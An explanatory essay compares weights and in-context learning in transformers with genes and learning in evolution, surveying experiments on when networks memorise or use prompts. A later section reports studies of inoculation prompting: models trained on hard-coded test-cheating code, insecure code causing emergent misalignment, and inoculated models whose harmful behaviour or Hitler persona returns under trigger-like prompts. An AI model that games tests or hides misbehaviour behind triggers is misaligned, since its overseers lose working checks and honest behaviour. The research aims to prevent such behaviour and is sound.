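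The two sides also mean different things by a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in principle it can already produce any solution. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. One attempt in ten billion would succeed, so no practical search would find the proof. If training on easier problems raises each step to 80%, about one attempt in nine succeeds. The model could already take every step before training, but only after training can it find the proof in a practical number of attempts.

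AlphaGo Zero is the clearest evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities a network already has. Its first network played randomly, so it could have made any legal move, but it could not yet play Go at a superhuman level. It learned from 29 million games, using a search that found better moves than the network chose alone. Language models start with far more knowledge, so a short period of training may mostly bring out what they already have. Yue's results may therefore reflect the training methods and the amount of training he tested more than a limit of reinforcement learning in general.

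## Do a network's weights and its context divide the work as genes and learning do?

In small experiments, a network's weights and context largely divide the work as genes and learning do. Networks tend to store a solution in their weights if the task stays the same during training, and to take it from the prompt if the task keeps changing and the prompt is reliable. Unlike most organisms, a network may keep using a perfectly reliable prompt even when the task never changes. It is still unclear whether in-context learning speeds up later learning in the weights, as the Baldwin effect would suggest.

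### What corresponds to what

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, proposed the comparison and tested it on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The weights correspond to genes, and in-context learning corresponds to plasticity, because one set of weights can give different outputs for different prompts. A prompt is like a lifetime, and the tasks behind successive training examples are like the environments that successive generations face. Training also produces the ability to learn from context, just as evolution produces plasticity.

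Ku and colleagues claim that the two systems solve the same kind of problem, not that they work in the same way. Gradient descent corrects a single network directly, whereas evolution selects among chance variants in a population. But the network's loss depends on what it produces after using the prompt, just as an animal's fitness in the Baldwin effect depends on what it does after learning.

### Networks that learn not to learn

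In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) asked when training produces a network that adapts during its lifetime and when it produces one with a fixed response. They used recurrent networks, whose weights did not change during each lifetime while their internal activity carried information about what had happened.

In their simplest task, a lifetime consists of T pulls on two levers. One lever always pays 0. The other has an average payout μ, which the program draws for each lifetime from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ_p. Single pulls vary around μ. If a player tries the uncertain lever n times and then keeps to whichever lever looks better, its expected total is

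−n + E[(T − n) · μ · P(μ̂ > 0)],

where μ̂ is the player's estimate of μ after n tries.

Suppose a single try reveals μ exactly. If σ_p is 2, the uncertain lever is better in 31% of lifetimes, and trying it is worthwhile on average if a lifetime has at least four pulls. If σ_p is 0.5, it is better in only 2% of lifetimes, and trying it is worthwhile on average only if a lifetime has at least about 240 pulls. When payoffs vary a lot from pull to pull, the player needs more tries to learn μ and may not live long enough to make up for what those tries lose.

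A fixed response is therefore best when the same lever is nearly always right, and also when the right lever differs between lifetimes but takes too long to find. The usual rule that selection should fix whatever stays the same covers only the first case.

The trained networks behaved much as this calculation predicts, with a sharp boundary between learning and not learning. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks close to this boundary, each with different random starting weights. Some never tried the uncertain lever, while others explored and learned, so chance partly determined whether a network learned.

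The same pattern appeared in a maze that had a small reward in a fixed place, and a medium and a large reward that moved between lifetimes. Networks with short lifetimes went straight to the small reward, those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium one, and those with the longest searched for the large one.

### Which data produce in-context learning?

Language models learn from context although nobody designs their training data to require it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues investigated why in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They trained networks on Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The network saw eight drawings with their labels, then had to label a ninth. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels in its weights.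 In "bursty" sequences, the character in the ninth drawing also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy the label from those examples.

The researchers tested in-context learning with new characters, which they labelled 0 or 1 at random in each sequence. They tested in-weights learning with familiar characters that did not appear among the first eight.

In-context learning became stronger when more sequences were bursty, there were more characters, each character had several possible labels, and drawings of the same character varied more. These changes generally weakened in-weights learning. Chan and colleagues were surprised that varied drawings strengthened in-context learning, because variation makes the task harder. The variation seems to have hindered memorising more than copying.

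A network could do both when some characters were much more common than others. In these experiments, the probability of the x-th most common character was proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 1 and 12,800 characters (the originals plus rotated and mirrored versions), the ten most common account for about 29% of the drawings, while the 10,000th accounts for one in 100,000. The network memorised the ten most common characters but never the rare ones, and it could still learn new characters from context. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same curve.

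Training on a rare character does little to store its label in the network's weights, much as selection was too weak to make any one of the rodents' 1,000 landmarks innate.

The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights never learned from context on these data, although Lange and Sprekeler's recurrent networks adapted when their training rewarded it.

### How in-context learning can disappear

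Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023) and found that in-context learning peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. All their sequences were bursty, so the network could always have copied the right label from the context. Ku and colleagues compare the fading of in-context learning to the genetic assimilation in Waddington's flies.

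Singh and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of learning compete for room in the network. In-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly in wider networks, which have more room. Extra width did not consistently help networks whose training data allowed only in-context learning, so it probably helped the others by reducing the competition. Penalising large weights prevented the fading for as long as the researchers trained the networks, possibly because in-context learning needs smaller weights.

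They also suggested why memorising labels in the weights eventually replaces copying them from the context. A transformer retrieves information from its input through an operation called attention, which spreads across several items instead of picking out exactly one. Copying may therefore always leave a small error that memorised labels can avoid.

Later work qualifies the comparison with assimilation. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a two-layer network that saw only two labelled drawings before each question. After in-context learning had faded, the network still needed the right label somewhere in its prompt. It chose that label over the other one 98.7% of the time when the label was present but next to the wrong drawing, and produced it only 0.08% of the time when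 it was absent.

The weights had stored which label belonged to which character, but the network could use this information only to choose among labels in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning". In biological terms it is partial assimilation, because the prompt no longer has to show the character with its label but must still contain the label.

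### Ku and colleagues' 819 runs

Ku and colleagues varied task stability and prompt reliability separately. They used two tasks and trained a four-layer transformer for 50,000 steps.

| | Sine waves | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Ten points near a wave, then a position on it | Two labelled drawings, one of the same character as the question |
| Answer | The wave's height at that position | The character's current label, 0 or 1 |
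| Environmental stability | α, from 0 (an unrelated wave at each step) to 1 (the same wave throughout) | α, from 0 (each label flips half the time) to 1 (labels never flip) |
| Cue reliability | Variance of the random error in the points, from 1.5 down to 0 | Probability that a label in the prompt is right, from 0.5 to 1 |

For each task they combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of reliability. Nine more settings varied the number of characters, bringing the total to 273. They trained three networks on each setting, or 819 in all.

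To see which strategy a network used, they gave it a prompt from an unrelated task, so that the prompt and the current training task implied different answers. They then measured how far its output was from each answer and calculated

S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights).

If the output differs from the prompt's answer by 0.1 and from the training task's answer by 0.9, S is 0.9 and the network is mostly using the prompt. An S near 0.5 could mean that the network is mixing the two strategies or using neither.

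At the end of training, the results mostly matched the biological theory of predictability. Networks relied more on their weights when the task was stable, especially if it never changed, and more on context when the task changed but the prompts were reliable. One subheading in the paper states that stable environments favour in-context learning, but the abstract and the text contradict it. With handwritten characters, the reliability of the prompt mattered most whenever α was below 0.95.

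How often the labels change helps explain this threshold. If questions were spread evenly over the characters, each character would come up about once every 13 steps. At α = 0.9, its label flips every 20 steps on average, so the weights would be trained on each label only once or twice before it changed. At α = 0.99, they would be trained on it about 16 times.

The sine-wave result is harder to interpret, because greater stability also made the waves more alike. The wave's height and starting position, together written θ, changed by the rule

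θ_t = αθ_{t−1} + (1 − α)θ̃_t,

where θ̃_t is a new random pair of values. At α = 0.8, averaging old values with new ones reduces the spread of heights and positions to a third of what it is at α = 0. A network could then do fairly well by storing the average wave, without following any of the changes. Lack of variety may therefore account for part of the apparent effect of stability.

### The easier strategy comes first

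In the handwritten-character task, networks trained with labels that never changed relied on context at first and gradually shifted to using their weights. In the sine-wave task at α = 0.8, networks relied on their weights at first and shifted to using context later, especially if the prompt was reliable.

Ku and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each strategy is to learn. A transformer needs many examples to memorise labels for 1,623 characters, but copying a label from a matching drawing is simple for it. Storing one typical wave is easy, but working out a new wave from ten points requires a complicated calculation.

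They measured the difficulty of each strategy by adding up the loss over all 50,000 steps in conditions that strongly favoured it. For in-context learning, the task changed constantly and the prompt was perfectly reliable. For in-weights learning, the task never changed and the prompt was at its least reliable. The total loss was lower for in-context learning with handwritten characters and for in-weights learning with sine waves, which matched the order in which the strategies appeared.

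They then made memorising easier by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. This cut the number of random draws needed to see every character at least once from about 13,000 to about 520. When the task was stable but not completely fixed (α = 0.999) and prompts were right 95% of the time, the network relied first on its weights and later on context. With all 1,623 characters, it had relied on context from early on.

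This is good evidence that difficulty determines which strategy comes first. The later move to context may simply have happened because the training program gradually reduced the size of its steps. Towards the end, the weights would have responded more slowly when a label flipped, so stored labels would have been out of date more often, while the prompts stayed as accurate as before.

### Why did context persist in a stable task?

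Biologists expect a stable environment to select against plasticity, because maintaining it takes animals energy. But when the labels for handwritten characters never changed and the prompts were always right, the networks still relied much more on context than on their weights after 50,000 steps. Ku and colleagues suggest that continuing to use context may put a network at almost no disadvantage, or that memorising the labels was too difficult.

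The first explanation fits the break-even rule for animals, since no fixed response can do better than a learned one that is always right and has no drawbacks.

The hiding effect would also slow the move from context to the weights. If a network gives the right label a probability of 50% without using context, training pushes up that label's score with a strength of 0.5. When context raises the probability to 99.9%, the push is only 0.001, so training puts very little pressure on the weights to store the label.

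Third, the runs may have been too short for reliance on context to fade. Ku and colleagues trained each network on 6.4 million sequences. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, in-context learning and the hybrid strategy coexisted from about 3 million sequences to about 20 million, with in-context learning dominant at first. The networks and tasks differed, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

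Singh and colleagues found one way to make in-context learning last. When the matching example in the prompt was the same drawing as the question, rather than another person's version of the character, the network kept using context. This supports the view that a network switches to using its weights because copying from context is slightly less accurate, and that it keeps using context when copying is just as accurate.

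### Does in-context learning speed up later learning in the weights?

In the Baldwin effect, learning helps a population evolve a difficult solution. Ku and colleagues ask whether in-context learning might similarly help a network acquire one in its weights, but they do not test this.

Singh and colleagues found help in the other direction. When their two-layer network learns in context, the first layer attaches information about each drawing to the label that follows it. The second layer then finds the label whose drawing matches the question and copies it. In the hybrid strategy, the second layer does almost the same job, but the first layer processes each label by itself, and the match depends on which label the character had during training.

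The slow hybrid strategy helps build a second layer that in-context learning can use. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network was stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training.

That second layer might have helped only because of earlier in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with networks that had trained only on the hybrid strategy. Second layers taken after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning no longer appeared, even when the researchers switched to data on which it would have worked. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

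They also built a small mathematical model of it, with the loss

L = (‖ABC − abc‖² + μ) · ‖DBC − dbc‖² + k‖ad‖².

Each letter stands for a list of numbers, and abc for all the products of one number from each of a, b and c. Training adjusts the small letters, and the capitals are their targets. In-context learning and the hybrid strategy both need b and c, but in-context learning also needs a, while the hybrid strategy also needs d. The last term penalises keeping both a and d.

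Because d is a longer list, it takes longer to learn. In the simulation, a was almost learned, then fell back to zero as d replaced it. If μ is zero, in-context learning alone can reduce the first term to zero, and then it lasts. This result led the researchers to try identical drawings.

Neither the model nor the two-layer network shows that in-context learning speeds up learning of the hybrid strategy. A one-layer network, which never learned from context, learned the hybrid strategy just as well. In both the model and the two-layer network, the hybrid strategy briefly got slightly worse while in-context learning was forming.

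Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) give stronger evidence for a Baldwin-like effect in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights to translate strings of letters using five invented phrasebooks in turn. At each stage, the letters shift by one place and a phrasebook replaces each pair of letters with another pair. The model had to give the final string without writing out the intermediate strings. Because of the shifts, each pair in the final string depends on 15 uses of phrasebook rules. A model that knows only a few of the rules will therefore almost always be wrong, much like an individual with a few correct connections in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

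The researchers first taught the model to use phrasebooks in its prompt. They then trained it on a different set, the target phrasebooks, with useful rules in the prompt, and gradually removed all the rules. Training corrected the model only on its translations, never on the text of the rules. This method needed about a tenth as many examples as training without any rules in the prompt, and afterwards the model could translate without the rules.

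In a simplified mathematical model, Zhu and colleagues proved that the advantage grows exponentially with the number of phrasebooks, though their proof that ordinary gradient descent learns quickly covers only two phrasebooks. They also found that when most rules were in the prompt, the gradient usually pointed to the right version of a missing rule, but it became less accurate as more rules were missing. Rules in the prompt therefore make each stored rule useful before the model has stored the others, just as learning in the 1987 simulation made each correct gene useful before the others were in place.

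The model learned little if the rules in the prompt were wrong, if it had not first learned to use phrasebooks, or if the prompt always contained every rule it needed. It stored only rules whose absence increased the loss, much as selection can favour an inborn fear of snakes only if some monkeys fail to learn that fear from adults.

In-context learning also seems to have influenced which layers stored the rules. The layers that came to store each phrasebook ended at roughly the layer where the original model started using that phrasebook from the prompt.

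Whether context guides or hides learning in the weights may depend on how much of the answer it supplies. In the handwritten-character task, the prompt contained the whole answer, which left little for the weights to learn. In the translation task, the prompt usually supplied most but not all of the rules, so storing a missing rule in the weights improved the result immediately.

But Zhu and colleagues chose the help and decided when to remove it, whereas Ku and colleagues asked about in-context learning that arises and fades on its own. Researchers could test the effect of such learning by training two sets of networks on the same stable task, preventing one set from using context, and comparing how quickly each set stores the solution in its weights.

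## What does the theory predict that language models fix in their weights?

The theory predicts that a language model will store common, stable facts in its weights and take rare or changing ones from context. If its training tasks vary enough, it will store a general procedure instead of separate answers. It will also store less of whatever its training prompts already supply. Experiments mostly support these three predictions, though a behaviour that the prompt supplied during training can return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. A fourth prediction, that a model leaves the last details of a skill to context, has only indirect support.

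Ku and colleagues drew the parallel with biology for stable and changing tasks. The other parallels in the table are inferences from the biology. Researchers have run experiments that bear on them, but they explain their results in other terms.

| Prediction | Counterpart in biology | Source of the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Weights store common, stable facts | Selection fixes responses that stay correct and that animals use often | Ku and colleagues for stability, inference for frequency |
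| Varied tasks lead to a general procedure | Selection improves learning when the right response keeps changing | Inference |
| Weights store less of what the prompt supplies | The hiding effect | Inference |
| The last details stay in context | The last question marks in the 1987 model | Inference |

### Common and stable facts

Suppose a model's training texts mention the capital of France 100,000 times and the opening hours of a village library five times. The capital stayed the same, but the library changed its hours twice. The model gets many chances during training to store the capital in its weights, and the stored answer will nearly always be right. Because the opening hours appear only five times, and some of those mentions are out of date, the model should do better by reading the current hours in its prompt.

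Small networks behave this way. Chan and colleagues trained networks that memorised common characters but not rare ones, and Ku and colleagues trained networks that relied more on their weights when the task was stable. But if prompts had always been right during training, networks tended to follow a prompt that contradicted the task, even when the task had never changed. Whether a model sticks to a stored fact may therefore depend on how reliable its training prompts were, as well as on how well it stored the fact.

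Ku and colleagues changed the task as their networks trained, whereas language models usually train on texts from different years in mixed order. When a fact has changed over those years, the texts contain conflicting versions of it, and the model may learn to associate each version with a date.

A language model also learns to predict every word of a text, while these networks learned only from a final answer. If an article names a minister in its first line and again in its last, the model can copy the name when predicting the second mention, but it has no earlier mention to copy when predicting the first. Training should therefore store facts in the weights mainly through their first mention in each text.

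### One procedure or many answers

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines when transformers memorise their training tasks and when they learn a general method. In one experiment, each task was an urn containing several types of ball in fixed proportions. The network saw a series of balls drawn from an urn, each put back before the next draw, and had to predict the next ball. All training sequences came from a limited set of urns.

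One strategy is to store those urns in the weights and use the draws to work out which of them is in play. The other is to estimate the proportions from the draws alone. If n_red of n draws were red and there are m types of ball, the best general estimate in this experiment is

p(red) = (n_red + 1)/(n + m).

Suppose there are two colours, and the training urns were 90% and 20% red. The network is given 100 draws from a new urn, 50 of them red. The 20% urn matches these draws much better than the 90% urn, so a network that has memorised the training urns gives red a probability of 20%. The general method gives 51/102, or 50%. Both strategies use the prompt, but memorisation needs weights that store particular urns, while the general method needs weights that store a way of estimating any urn.

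In a 2023 study, Raventós and colleagues trained networks to work out the linear formula behind a set of example points. Networks trained on few formulas memorised them, but those trained on more than a certain number, the task-diversity threshold, learned a general method for finding the formula.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. After N steps of training, their formula for the log odds of memorising over generalising is

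η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is how much lower the loss on the training tasks is with memorising, ΔK is a measure of how much more complex memorising is, and α and γ are constants. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy requires. Memorising requires a record of every urn, so its complexity grows with the number of urns. Early in training the simpler general method wins. As N grows, the advantage in loss can outweigh the extra complexity, and the network then begins to memorise at about

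N* = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK would quadruple N*. In the urn experiment, N* grew faster than the number of urns, so with more urns, each one had to appear more times before the network memorised the set. This also fits the first prediction, since items that are rare among many others enter the weights late.

The researchers fitted three constants for each kind of task, and the formula then predicted the networks' outputs closely. For the linear formulas, the average R² was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But the researchers considered only two strategies, and networks could have more.

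Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found four such mechanisms. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ten symbols generated by K Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. The network could either identify which training chain it was seeing or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. It could do either by using how often each symbol occurred or which symbol followed which.

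The network always began by estimating how often each symbol occurred. If K was below a first threshold, it then memorised the chains, identifying them first by symbol frequencies and gradually by pairs of symbols. Above that threshold, it switched abruptly to estimating how often each pair occurred, which also works for chains it has never seen.

For K just above the first threshold, the network eventually stopped using the general method and memorised the chains. The general phase lasted longer as K approached a second threshold, K₂*. Its length was roughly proportional to 1/(K₂* − K)², so halving the distance to K₂* made it about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues infer that above K₂* the network would generalise indefinitely, because it cannot reliably encode and retrieve so many chains. Each chain has 100 probabilities, so a thousand chains have 100,000.

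It is less clear whether the general method is ever permanent. Raventós and colleagues thought that, with enough tasks, more training only brings a network closer to the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drift towards memorising even with many tasks, though in their formula N* can approach infinity if the two strategies make nearly the same predictions. The second threshold that Gibson and colleagues propose depends instead on the network's capacity.

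The closest counterpart in biology is the fruit-fly experiment in which the bitter fruit switched every generation and the flies evolved better learning. In networks, training can favour a general method even when every task stays the same, because there are too many tasks to store. Making 1,000 landmarks innate in the island's rodents is difficult for a similar reason.

### What the prompt already supplies

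If a prompt already produces a behaviour during training, the weights need to change little. *Inoculation prompting* relies on this idea. When the training data contain an unwanted behaviour, researchers add an instruction to produce it, then use the trained model without that instruction.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took finished models and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. In one test, all the example answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, later answered in capitalised English 75% of the time if asked to be concise and 35% of the time otherwise. When the instruction was to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish without capitals at least 96% of the time. When the training prompts included neither instruction,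 it showed just one of the two traits in at most 3% of answers.

They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that this can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the model was told during training that it was malicious and evil, it gave far fewer such answers once the instruction was removed. It still wrote insecure code, which the instruction had not mentioned.

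In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to do this, the resulting model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, the model also did better than it had before fine-tuning, although every training example was a cheat.

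Wichers and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect:

T_after − T_before = k(T* − T_prompt).

T_before and T_after are how strongly the model shows a behaviour under ordinary prompts before and after training. T* is the level that training rewards, T_prompt is the level the instruction produces before training, and k is how far the change carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time, or 80% of the time when told to, and is then trained on examples that all show cheating. If k is 1, training with the instruction raises its cheating rate under ordinary prompts by 20 points, to 25%. Training without the instruction would raise it to 100%.

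A prompt can produce the hiding effect just as learning does. If the prompt already brings the model's outputs close to the training examples, changing the weights hardly reduces the loss.

In four tests, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training were usually better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The formula also explains one failure, in which a model trained on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful, learned neither trait. The instruction had probably already produced both, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

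Tan and colleagues found further support by teaching a model that "Alice" speaks German and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then training it on German answers. If the prompts in this second stage said "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob, but if they said "You are a helpful assistant", it began answering in German as Bob too. Calling the model Alice did not prevent this if it had never learned that Alice speaks German, so the instruction worked only when it already made German answers more likely.

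Other results fit the theory less well. In the Python experiment, none of the instructions made the original model cheat, yet they reduced cheating after training. Perhaps they made cheating slightly more likely, but not enough for any to appear in the samples. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on number lists written by a model that preferred owls, and the trained model's preference for owls rose. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, while one to love birds did not. The theory doesn't easily explain this result, because an instruction to hate owls seems unlikely to supply a preference for them.

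### Missing or merely dormant?

The instruction may also work because the model learns the behaviour but associates it with the instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by giving inoculated models prompts that resembled the training instruction.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned 90 individually harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained this way gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same answer format as those 90 examples. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent. The nine models in which inoculation had worked gave his name almost every time when the instruction was present.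 Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also often brought the name back.

In an experiment with insecure code, harmless prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant" led inoculated models to give harmful answers but had no such effect on the original model, so the inoculated models had stored something during training. Tan and colleagues had already found that prompts could bring back inoculated behaviour, and suggested that models might learn to show it only after a trigger.

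Two further studies support this account. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker in the training instructions. A prompt containing the marker raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on tasks like those in training, and prompts that negated the instruction often had a similar effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring the behaviour back if it put the network in an internal state like the one during training. Similarity of wording or meaning was a weaker predictor. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

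The two explanations are compatible, because the instruction can reduce how much training has to change the model, while the model associates what it does learn with the instruction. Both fit a result from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. Repeating the instruction after training produced harmful answers to other questions 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself under the instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. A model's own answers should already be likely under the instruction, so it has less to learn from them.

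In biological terms, the result looks more like genetic accommodation than a trait that never evolved, because the behaviour now depends on a cue. We should therefore predict that the weights store less of the behaviour as a default, though they may still store it as a response to the right prompt.

### Details that context supplies cheaply

In the 1987 model, some question marks remained because guessing the last few settings barely reduced fitness. Similarly, a network should keep taking the last details of a skill from its prompts if they supply those details almost perfectly. Suppose a model learns to write contracts for one firm, and every training prompt includes the firm's address. It might store the layout and standard clauses in its weights but still copy the address from the prompt, even though the address never changes.

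The closest test is the one by Ku and colleagues in which networks kept using perfectly reliable prompts in a stable task. But each answer was a single label, so the test could not show whether a network stores most of a skill and leaves the rest to context. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues similarly predicts that a network will need a very long time to store a detail if storing it lowers the loss only slightly (a small ΔL).

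A direct test could use a skill with 20 rules and put all of them in every training prompt. After training, researchers would remove one rule at a time from the prompt and see which ones the network still followed. They could then repeat the training with a small penalty for using the prompt. If the theory is right, the network should store more of the rules in its weights, as Mayley's simulated animals were born with more of their behaviour when learning carried a penalty.

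### Where networks differ from evolving populations

Gradient descent calculates a separate change for every weight, whereas selection acts on whole animals. A gene that improves fitness by 0.005% may disappear by chance, but many small changes to a weight add up if they are in the same direction. A network can therefore store far rarer facts than genes could. It may also store the last details of a skill late in training, when selection might never have fixed them in genes. A penalty on large weights could still prevent the network from storing either.

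Ordinary training also has no population of competing networks. In the 1987 model, question marks spread partly by hitch-hiking with the correct genes of one successful individual. This can't happen in a single network, so if the network relies on context for the last details, the cause must be something else, such as weak gradients.

Using context may also carry no penalty, because the usual training loss measures only how well the model predicts. The extra computing that a long prompt takes does not raise the loss. Without a penalty, stability alone does not favour moving a solution into the weights. Something else must favour the move, such as greater accuracy or prompts that sometimes lack the answer.

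### Can behaviour reveal what a network stores?

Suppose two programs multiply single-digit numbers. One looks up the answer in a stored table of 81 products, and the other adds the first number repeatedly. If training rewards only correct answers, both get the same score, so we can't tell from the score whether a network stores the products in its weights or works them out each time.

The same problem can arise in neural networks. Gibson and colleagues describe two mechanisms that can make the best general predictions for Markov chains. One, called an induction head, finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what came next. The other summarises the whole sequence and uses the summary to adjust later calculations. This second mechanism usually identifies memorised chains, but the researchers showed in a simplified model that it can also handle new ones in some network designs.

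This matters for selection theorems, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for in 2021. With such a theorem, one could use what a process selects for to infer something about the internal structure of the systems it produces. For example, one might try to prove that any system that is good at predicting draws from unfamiliar urns must represent the proportions of the balls. Even if this were true, the weights might contain only a method for estimating proportions. The network would then build a new representation from each prompt and would have none before the first draw.

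A theorem would need further assumptions to show that the weights store the structure, such as limited memory, a penalty on calculation, or training that favours simple solutions. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues rests on the last assumption, so it can predict different strategies from the same training tasks.

More varied tests can rule out some possibilities. A network that has memorised its urns fails on new ones, and a prompt that resembles the training instruction can expose a behaviour that ordinary tests miss. But if two mechanisms give the same answers to every prompt, researchers can only tell them apart by examining the network itself. Gibson and colleagues did this by replacing the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the predictions changed.
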